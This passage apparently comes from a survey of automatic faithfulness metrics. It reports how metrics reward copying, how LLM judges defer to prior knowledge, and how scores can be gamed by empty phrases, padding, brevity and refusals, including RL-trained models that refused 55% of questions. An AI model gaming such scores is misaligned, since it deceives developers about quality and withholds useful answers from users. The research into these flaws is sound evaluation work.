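For summaries, Durmus and colleagues used two measures of copying. Coverage is the percentage of the summary's words that also appear in the article. Density is the average length of the copied segments, and its usual formula gives long segments extra weight:

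density = Σ (length of copied segment)² / number of words in the summary

Here are both measures for three summaries of an article that says "The town council voted seven to two to close the library in May".

| Summary | Faithful | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town council voted seven to two to close the library in May | yes | 100% | 13.0 |
| The town council voted seven to two to close the library in June | no | 92% | 11.1 |
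| Councillors decided by a 7–2 margin to shut the library in May | yes | 42% | 1.4 |

Both measures score the false summary far higher than the faithful paraphrase. Copying is related to faithfulness, since a sentence copied verbatim rarely misstates its source. But it fails as a measure of faithfulness because it cannot distinguish faithful from unfaithful summaries that copy the same amount.

### Density against trained metrics

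Durmus and colleagues compared density with FactCC and DAE, two trained metrics based on entailment, using the SummEval experts' consistency ratings for 16 systems. Density matched the ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both trained metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with the ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with people | Correlation with density |
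|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Part of the difference between the columns is expected, because human ratings contain random errors and density does not. But a perfect faithfulness metric would correlate with density only slightly more than the ratings do, and the ratings' correlation with density was probably about 0.4. If it was 0.4, then among summaries of equal density, the partial correlation with human ratings is only about 0.17 for FactCC and 0.13 for DAE.

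The same pattern appeared in chatbot replies meant to be based on a Wikipedia passage. An entailment metric built for this task had a correlation of 0.37 with human judgements and 0.51 with density. Density and coverage both correlated significantly more strongly with human judgements than the metric did.

For the general quality of replies, the simple features were length and perplexity (how badly a language model predicts the text). On one of three collections, combining the two matched human judgements significantly better than any trained metric did. Longer replies did not consistently get higher scores from one metric, USL-H, though. Its correlation with length was 0.51 on one collection, 0.36 on another and −0.21 on the third.

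Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each metric gave the higher score to the more faithful of two summarisers, both among all 16 systems and among a smaller group with an average human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

| Metric | All systems (%) | Faithful systems that copy little (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
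| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC on a newer base model | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| The same with adversarial training | 85.3 | 59.2 |

In the smaller group, the existing metrics did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. This group contains few systems, so chance could explain some of the shortfall.

The last row shows an attempt to remove the shortcut. Durmus and colleagues trained a model with two outputs, one for faithfulness and one for density. Training normally changes a model's internal representation of a text so that each output becomes more accurate. They reversed the changes that came from the density output, so the representation held less information about copying. The new metric's correlation with density was only 0.28. The model in the row above used the same training data and base model but had no density output, so the rise from 27.7 to 59.2 per cent is good evidence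 that relying on density had made the metric worse, though 59 per cent is still not far above guessing.

The evidence fits the first condition of the definition better than the second. Durmus and colleagues do not report whether FactCC and DAE still correlated with density in the smaller group. They infer that they did from the fact that all three lost accuracy together.

### Restriction of range

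A metric with no shortcuts would also do worse in such a group, for the same reason that consistency predicts overall quality less well when texts are about equally consistent. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the metric's errors stay the same size and the spread of true quality shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

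A correlation of 0.9 across a varied set of systems would fall to 0.38 among systems with a fifth of the spread. This restriction of range pulls correlations towards zero and ranking accuracy towards 50 per cent. Accuracy falls below 50 per cent only by chance or because the score responds to a feature that favours the worse system.

Godbole and Jia's results for six systems that answered search questions show how much can depend on a few systems.

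| System | Unsupported claims according to people (%) | Flagged by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 | 27.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 23.9 |

The two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.83, which falls to −0.44 without the two OpenAI models. The four remaining systems are too few to establish a negative relation, but the checker's apparent success depends on the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

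Differences between systems become harder to detect as the systems improve. Even with flawless labels, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10 and 20 per cent requires about 200 claims from each system. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, it requires about 2,300.

Small biases also start to matter when error rates are low. A checker that flags 70 per cent of unsupported claims and 15 per cent of supported ones would flag 15.6 per cent of the claims from a system with an error rate of 1 per cent, and 16.1 per cent from a system with a rate of 2 per cent. If the better system paraphrased more, and the checker wrongly flagged 16 per cent of its supported claims as a result, its total would rise to 16.5 per cent and it would look worse than the other system. A bias of one percentage point would hardly have been noticeable among the weaker systems of 2020.

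### Shortcuts in the training data

Metrics based on NLI can learn shortcuts from their training data. In SNLI, for example, negation is associated with contradiction, so a classifier can use negation to predict contradiction while ignoring the premise. Used as a metric, such a classifier might give a low score to a summary that correctly reports that a minister did not resign.

An entailment classifier can also learn to rely on word overlap. An annotator asked to write a sentence that follows from "Two dogs are running through a field" can drop some words and write "Dogs are running". If many annotators do this, shared words become a sign of entailment. A classifier that relies on them will accept "The airline sued the union" as following from "The union sued the airline", which has the same words. It will learn to use word order only if the training data contains enough pairs like this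 one.

FactCC's training data has a related weakness. Its correct and incorrect examples are both altered sentences from articles, so both tend to resemble the source. A faithful summary in entirely new words is unlike either kind of example.

The tests may not expose such shortcuts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts on about 30,000 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark that Godbole and Jia used. Most explanations relied on finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim, and few needed several steps of reasoning. However, the analysis left out the fifth of claims on which GPT-4o mini disagreed with the human label. These were probably harder on average, so the benchmark may be harder than the results suggest.

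Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small checker with one billion parameters. Its most common mistake on this benchmark was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the document's, which happened in 5.3 per cent of all examples. On scientific claims, its mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that the document supported, because the document did not spell out some detail.

Relying on matching words can also make a much larger checker reject a true claim. MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version marked "Water boils at 100C" as unsupported by a document that gave the temperature as 212F. The small checker, which writes out its reasoning, accepted the claim, although it first wrote that 100C equals 100F.

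### Copied errors and faithful paraphrases

Godbole and Jia looked for the same bias in their five checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo. They measured the share of each claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the document, and sorted the claims into five bands by this overlap. The checkers missed more unsupported claims as the overlap rose, and caught only about half of them in the top band for summaries and long answers. They also rejected more supported claims when the overlap was low.

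The checkers may make these errors because the claims are difficult, not because they count matching words. An unsupported claim that is mostly copied tends to contain a small error, such as a wrong month, which people can miss too. A supported claim that shares few words with the document may need more inference. Separating these explanations would require comparing equally difficult claims that share different numbers of words with the document.

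Accepting every heavily copied claim can also improve a checker's accuracy. If 95 per cent of these claims are supported, the checker is right about them 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the errors. Balanced accuracy within this group would reveal the problem, but an average over all kinds of claims might hide it. Using this checker to improve a summariser would push the summariser towards copying, even if readers preferred paraphrases.

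### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how well surface features alone could predict the human labels. They trained a small neural network on features such as word overlap, then used its predictions to sort summaries by difficulty. The least confident fifth of predictions formed a medium group. The remaining summaries were classed as easy if the network got the label right and hard if it got it wrong.

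All six metrics tested did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC did much worse on the medium and hard ones. AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval and GPT-4o mini, used as an LLM judge, declined less on the medium summaries but also did poorly on the hard ones.

Some of this drop comes from the method. When a human label is wrong, a network that predicts the right answer appears to have made a mistake, so mislabelled summaries collect in the hard group. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random and that the network is actually right about 750 of 1,000 summaries. It will appear right about 700, of which 25 are mislabelled, and wrong about 300, of which 75 are mislabelled. A perfect metric would therefore agree with 96 per cent of the labels in the easy group but only 75 per cent in the hard one.

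Label errors on this scale do occur. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that about 16 per cent of the labels in a collection drawn from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrong, enough to change how models ranked. So metrics do rely on surface features, but less than the hard cases suggest.

### Corrections and harmless rewording

A more direct test is to change a summary and see whether the score changes as it should. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with factual errors that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should score the corrected versions higher than the originals and the reworded versions about the same.

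Only GPT-4o mini consistently responded to corrections without also responding to harmless changes. QuestEval and SummaC hardly responded to the corrections. UniEval and AlignScore did, but they also responded to harmless changes. Some metrics' scores changed more after a rewording than after a real correction.

Adding a random sentence from the source to a summary raised most metrics' scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. If a metric averages over sentences, a copied sentence with a high score raises the average. For example, the three-sentence summary that SummaC scored at 0.67 would rise to 0.75 with a copied fourth sentence that scored 1. The higher score is valid as a measure of average support per sentence, but it misleads a developer who reads it as the chance that the summary has no errors, because the error is still there.

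MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave lower scores when rewording added negation to a summary. For example, one summary said that an author "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that the author "did not realize" that it was not on that day. One cause may be the link between negation and contradiction in NLI data.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the test on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They applied seven kinds of edit, from synonyms to further shortening. Scores from the larger version of MiniCheck barely changed after most edits, but negation lowered them, especially for the legal texts. AlignScore dropped sharply on the legal summaries after paraphrasing, negation or shortening.

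In both studies a language model wrote the edits and could have introduced real errors. Mujahid and colleagues checked for this with an NLI classifier, the same kind of tool whose reliability was in question, so a human check of the negated summaries would have been more convincing.

### What a judge already believes

GPT-4o mini did best in these tests, but like other large language models, it can judge a text against facts learned in training instead of against the source. Most sources are accurate, so this shortcut often gives the right verdict. Those facts become a spurious correlate of consistency when the source is wrong, fictional or newer than the model's training data.

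Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o mini as a scorer on Wikipedia articles and on copies altered to include a false statement. If an altered article calls Sydney the capital of Australia, for instance, a summary that names Sydney is faithful to it and one that names Canberra is not. GPT-4o mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2 per cent of cases with the original articles and 3.1 per cent with the altered ones.

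The judge made this mistake only 3.1 per cent of the time, but the average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed significantly. A developer who uses a fixed pass mark instead of comparing two summaries could therefore see a higher error rate.

A related test produced much larger effects. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type, and from 99.1 to 77.1 per cent when it was a plausible one. The effect may have been larger because these judges had only a bare answer, whereas GPT-4o mini had a whole article that supported the false claim.

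Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges do not solve the problem. Their results support this for model size, since larger Qwen models were sometimes worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. Reasoning also seems to help. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points without reasoning and 13.8 with it. Marking against a reference answer differs from reference-free scoring, but both require a judge to rely on the text it is given over what it already knows.

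### Long documents in pieces

The length of the source can affect a score too. Checkers with a limited input size split a long document into chunks, compare the claim with each chunk and keep the highest score. This fails when the evidence is spread across chunks. If page 2 of a report gives the mayor's birthday and page 9 gives the date she opened a bridge, no single chunk supports the claim that she opened the bridge on her birthday.

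To isolate the effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on documents of more than 500 words, once with the full text and once with chunks of about 500 words.

| Material | Supported claims accepted, full text (%) | Supported claims accepted, chunks (%) | Unsupported claims flagged, full text (%) | Unsupported claims flagged, chunks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | 84.4 | 63.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
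| Meeting summaries | 90.6 | 82.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 80.9 | 71.5 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| Answers to search questions | 86.0 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

Splitting the document into chunks made the checker accept fewer supported claims, by as much as 21 points for Wikipedia, and flag slightly more unsupported ones. Verdicts changed from supported to unsupported most often when the claim shared words with several chunks. A system whose summaries connect distant parts of a document, as good summaries often must, therefore gets a lower score than one that restates a single paragraph.

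Splitting a document can in principle cause the opposite error. If a checker had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding support in any one piece, and these mistakes were independent, an unsupported claim would pass 39 per cent of the time in a document of 50 pieces. The table shows no sign of this when documents are split into a few large chunks, but the risk is greater for SummaC, which compares single sentences.

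### Length and the judges of 2026

Longer texts contain more for a metric to match. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, found this problem in a relevance metric that adds up the important words and phrases a summary shares with its document. Without a correction, the whole document would score highest. They added a length penalty, which also brought the metric's ranking of systems closer to people's rankings. Human ratings may need a correction too, since they cite earlier work in which people who rated summaries without a reference text favoured longer ones.

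Recent studies have reached different conclusions about how answer length affects LLM judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one.

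| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be chance. The preference for padding is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Formatting had a stronger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, while people had only a slight preference.

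Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no effect of length in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. It was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two with the clearest bias in Soumik's test. Unlike Soumik, who used padded copies, Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from different chatbots, where length is mixed up with quality.

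The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance would typically produce values between 0.01 and 0.02, and if better answers tend to be longer, even the choices of a judge with no length bias should correlate with length. The padded pairs test more directly whether a judge rewards length for its own sake, but they cover older models. Both studies asked which answer was better overall, so neither shows whether length affects judgements of faithfulness.

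The judges of 2026 agree closely with people on faithfulness in at least one setting. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, five judges had kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 with human labels for factual consistency, with GPT-5.5 at 0.79 and Qwen3.6-Plus the highest at 0.88. These overall figures could still hide a bias, because the remaining mistakes might fall mainly on paraphrases or on copied text with one wrong detail. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the newest judges' faithfulness errors by amount of copying. Producing one with Godbole and Jia's method would require the new judges' verdicts on the same claims, but no new human labels.

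## How scores can be raised without better text

A reference-free metric needs only the input and the generated text, so a system can score its own drafts and keep the highest-scoring one. Because real metrics make mistakes, searching for high scores tends to find texts that the metric overrates.

### Searching for the highest score

Deutsch and colleagues put the problem in general terms. A text generator assigns scores to possible outputs y for an input x, then looks for the best one. A reference-free metric M also assigns a score to each x and y, so the same search works with the metric in the generator's place:

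g(x) = argmax M(x, y), over all possible texts y

Suppose a system g always outputs the text that scores highest on a reference-free metric M. A system can't search for the highest-scoring text with a reference-based metric, because it has no reference when it writes. If researchers compare systems by M alone, g wins by definition, and other systems make progress by getting better at finding high-scoring text, even if the text itself is no better.

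No computer can try every text, so Deutsch and colleagues used three approximate methods:

- **Direct search.** The metric Prism-src scores a translation by the average log-probability that a translation model gives it. Running that model as a translator finds text that scores well.
- **Greedy extraction.** For summaries, a program repeatedly adds the source sentence that raises the score most, up to a fixed number of sentences.
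- **Reranking.** An ordinary system writes several candidates, and the metric picks one.

They compared the results with systems from a 2019 translation competition and two collections of news summaries. In every case, the texts found by the searches scored highest on the targeted metric. For German to English, reranking with COMET-QE, a metric trained to predict human ratings, produced a COMET-QE score of 0.478, 38 per cent higher than the best competition entry's 0.347. By reference-based metrics, though, the texts were often average or worse. Summaries chosen to maximise QuestEval, the question-answering metric, ranked near the bottom of one collection by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs.

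A German sentence says that a man isn't ill but just has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. On Prism-src, where scores closer to zero are better, a translation in which he "has only one powerful cat" scored −0.4, and the correct human translation scored −1.6.

Human references often scored below machine output, even from systems that had not searched for high scores. In German-to-English translation, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations. Nearly all the summarisers scored higher than the human summaries on QuestEval, but this is weaker evidence of bias. In SummEval, one of the two collections, the reference summaries are less faithful than most systems' output, so a faithfulness metric should rank them low.

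Deutsch and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the optimised texts, because a fair comparison would have required new ratings of all the other systems too. They used reference-based metrics instead. The substitution matters most for the QuestEval summaries, which are probably faithful because they consist of whole source sentences. For these summaries, a low ROUGE-2 score mainly suggests that their content differs from the reference's.

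In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing human evidence. They had a translation system generate 20 candidates and kept the one that a metric scored as most similar to the others. When the metric was COMET, the system's COMET score for English to Chinese rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Compared with human scores for single translations, COMET overrated the translations it had been used to select. Two language models used as judges had a similar bias. When one of them was used to select the translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06 and the COMET score fell.

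The chosen translations may still be better than the system's usual output. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred translations chosen this way, so the score may exaggerate a real improvement. Even an unbiased metric is expected to exaggerate somewhat. If scores and quality are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across drafts, the best-scoring of 20 drafts will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the metric but only about 0.93 above it in quality. Quality can even fall if some of the highest scores go to very bad translations.

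### Whether a scorer favours its own kind

In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used enlarged versions of the Prism model to score the 2019 competition entries. The best version matched human rankings of systems about as well as BLEU did, even though its own translations had average or worse BLEU scores for most languages. A scorer can therefore identify translations better than its own. They also found no evidence that the scorer's similarity to a system biased the results.

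Deutsch and colleagues replied that such a bias does exist. They treated the metric's own best output as a reference and measured how similar each system's output was to it. For translation, these similarities correlated with the metric's scores at 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. But they accepted that Agrawal and colleagues had found no sign of this bias distorting the rankings. The correlations could also be high because better systems tend to resemble the metric's own output more, if that output is reasonably good.

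The two findings are compatible, because the competition entries were not written to maximise Prism-src. A metric can rank such systems well and still fail once developers optimise for it.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores for diagnosis rather than to measure progress. A developer could use one to find summaries that need checking, but should not conclude that the summariser with the higher average score is better. They would rather spend money on collecting references. For faithfulness, however, they see no obvious benefit in a reference, so they would keep reference-free scores as descriptive statistics that nobody tries to maximise.

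### Phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace raised scores without a search. They took the top fifth of summaries according to each metric and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. From these they arrived at the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a second phrase for each metric, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Then they scored the phrases alone and at the end of real summaries.

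They picked the following examples to illustrate the effect. The phrase is "The document discusses" for MiniCheck and a full sentence for the others.

| Metric | Summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last column is the average of the other two. The weak sentence is no better, but averaging it with the empty one raises the score. SummaC and AlignScore rose by more than averaging would explain.

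Across all the summaries, the phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on these four metrics. Adding a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. These gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by models such as GPT-4 and much smaller models. A developer could therefore move a weak summariser past a strong one on a leaderboard by adding the same few words to every output.

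Adding a sentence from the source also raised most scores, except those from QuestEval and GPT-4o mini, the LLM judge. The instruction was to choose the source sentence least relevant to the summary, so the higher scores did not come from better coverage of the main points. The empty phrases also hardly changed GPT-4o mini's ratings, but text written to influence an LLM judge can still raise its ratings in other ways.

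If a metric's score is used to train a system, training can steer the system towards whatever unusual text scores well, such as summaries ending with "The document discusses". A developer who only wants to check ordinary output can fairly object that no normal summary ends this way, and that a metric can't be expected to handle input unlike anything in its training data. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary. The objection is also weakened by the fact that the phrase came from real summaries that had scored well.

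### Copying, brevity and refusals

Text can score highly on source support without using odd phrases. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a newspaper article about a library closure means for local readers. A checker counts the claims in each answer and reports the share that the article supports.

| Answer | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the closure, the reasons and where to borrow books, with one mistake | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
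| Copies the article's first sentence | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| "The council took a vote." | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| "There is a council. It has members. They can vote." | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| "I'm not able to answer that." | none | undefined, or 1.00 if the checker only looks for errors |

Only the first answer is useful, and it has the lowest defined score. Copying a sentence raises the score whether or not that sentence answers the question.

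Brevity can raise a score because the model can leave out claims it is less sure of. Suppose a model knows 20 facts about a person, five with 99 per cent confidence and 15 with 70 per cent, and that its confidence is accurate. If it states all 20, about 77 per cent of its claims will be true. Stating only the five safest raises that to 99 per cent, but the reader loses about ten true facts.

Benchmarks now try to block these routes. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests whether long answers stay within a document supplied with the question. LLM judges first disqualify answers that do not properly address the request, even if the document supports every word. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes an updated version of the test, explains that a short, evasive answer could otherwise get a high factuality score. It counts disqualified answers as inaccurate. Two answers that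 pass this filter can still differ greatly in how much they tell the reader.

For short factual questions, a common solution is to use a score that penalizes refusals, but less heavily than wrong answers. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right scores 50. One that attempts 60 and gets 45 right scores 56, and one that attempts only five and gets them all right scores less than 10.

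### Trivial truths

The fourth answer in the table, about the council and its members, is padding. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, studied how well padding raises factual precision, which is the share of claims that are true according to a source such as Wikipedia when a text is split into small claims. Their extreme example is a biography that says ten times that Joe Biden is a human, which gets a perfect score.

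The paper that introduced Core, a correction to FActScore, tested whether obvious or repeated facts raise factual precision scores. It trained two language models, Mistral 7B and GPT-2, to write biographies full of obvious facts and, separately, biographies that repeat one fact in different words. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and stores far less factual knowledge than Mistral 7B. The biographies were scored with FActScore, a standard measure of factual precision, with and without Core.

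| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 |

A biography by GPT-2 could score higher than an ordinary one by a much better model if it stated only obvious facts. Repetition didn't raise GPT-2's score, perhaps because a model must be able to state at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

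Core selects which claims to check. It first gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability of the claim given only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. "She exists" might have a probability of 0.99 and a weight of 0.01, while "She won an Olympic medal for rowing" might have a probability of 0.001 and a weight of 6.9. Core then picks the set of claims, none entailing another, that has the highest total weight. This removes repetition, and a further check removes claims that follow from the trivial facts. In effect, a text scores well under Core if its claims have support in the source and do not follow from one another.

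The Core correction lowered the scores of ordinary biographies by only about four points, but on a similar metric the score for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether the lower figure is closer to how a reader would rate the answers. They also warn that Core can't stop every kind of manipulation.

### Irrelevant sentences and the neutrality filter

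A neutrality filter blocks repetition but lets in irrelevant text. Suppose a story begins "The town council voted seven to two to close the library in May", and the filter uses Mersinias and Mahowald's threshold of 0.85. The probabilities below are made up.

| Next sentence | P(entailment) | P(neutral) | P(contradiction) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council held a vote. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | no |
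| No one on the council opposed the closure. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | no |
| The staff will move to a nearby school. | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | yes |
| Octopuses have three hearts. | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | yes |

The octopus sentence scores slightly higher than the relevant one. A program could continue with one unrelated fact after another and keep an average neutral probability of about 0.94, roughly twice the NLI-Score of any of the script-writing systems.

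A real classifier would reject some of these random facts, but a program can discard those and draw again. The GPT-J experiment avoided this problem mainly because GPT-J generated continuations of the prompt, so most of its candidates were at least loosely relevant and none were designed to exploit the filter.

### Entailment as a training reward

Choosing among finished drafts does not change the model, but reinforcement learning does. The model writes texts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score is called a reward.

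Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an NLI classifier as the reward for a model with 11 billion parameters that wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. To stop the model from forgetting how to summarise, they added a penalty for moving away from the original version:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log( p(original) / p(new) )

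Here p(original) and p(new) are the probabilities that the original and new models assign to the summary, and α sets the penalty's strength. Roit and colleagues tried a light penalty (α = 0.1) and a heavier one (α = 0.2), with different settings for randomness. Three people then gave yes-or-no ratings to each of 100 summaries per version.

| Version | Passed by the classifier (%) | Faithful according to people (%) | Includes the important points (%) | Concise (%) | Length in words |
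|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Heavier penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| Light penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

With the light penalty, the classifier's pass rate rose by 31 points and the human raters' pass rate by 29. Raising the score made these summaries more faithful, and the raters also judged them better in other ways. Some of those gains may only reflect the raters' better overall impression of the summaries.

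The training also removed most of the errors the classifier could detect. It passed 95 per cent of the final summaries, while people accepted only 57 per cent. If the rated sample is typical, at least 40 per cent of the summaries that passed were unfaithful, and further training on the same reward could do little to correct them. Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names, places and job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been one, but the article didn't mention it.

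Using the version with the heavier penalty, Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed between two stages of training, nearly always to a pass. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Such edits make a summary safer and slightly less informative. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, took this to an extreme and learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

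### Rewards for true claims

More recent work uses rewards based on factual precision to train models to answer open questions. These rewards measure factuality because the evidence comes from a web search rather than a source supplied with the question. Models can still exploit them in the same ways.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when an early version of its model was asked who Leon Wildes was. The model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate, but little of it was about Wildes.

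To prevent this, they combined three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a checker supports. R is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with different weights on these terms, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's. A win rate below 50 per cent means GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers.

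| Reward | True claims (%) | True claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

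When the model was rewarded for detail, it added general statements that had little to do with the question. These improved the answers' scores on both factual measures but made the answers worse in the judge's view. The relevance term fixed this, but giving detail more weight brought the problem back.

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers, perhaps partly because of the "+ 1" in the first term, which prevents division by zero. Without false claims, an answer with one true claim scores 1/2 and an answer with 49 scores 49/50, so the formula already rewards adding true claims.

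In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B with a reward of 1 if an LLM checker found no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with VeriScore, a precision-based score, and with an LLM judge's rating of overall quality. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which another LLM judges general helpfulness.

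| Reward | False claims in long answers (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| No contradiction anywhere | 37.5 | 53.9 |
| Judge's overall rating | 65.4 | 55.0 |

Training on VeriScore reduced errors but made the answers vaguer and less helpful. Training on overall quality scores slightly increased errors, so neither score could safely replace the other.

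The all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive for padding, because adding a true claim can't raise a reward that is already 1 or improve the reward of an answer that contains an error. When the researchers instead rewarded the percentage of claims without a contradiction, the model learned to add true but less relevant statements, and its win rate fell. Both versions looked only for contradictions, so the difference came from judging the answer as a whole.

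This reward still favours saying less. The answers became very short and uninformative when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak. With a suitable penalty, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims the model left out were wrong, so the shorter text was better in this case.

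Refusals also get the full reward, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything. After training, the model refused 55 per cent of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent of all questions, and its right answers from about 20 to 18 per cent. Most people would probably accept that trade in an assistant they use like an encyclopaedia, but perhaps not in a quiz.

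### Scores that count what is missing

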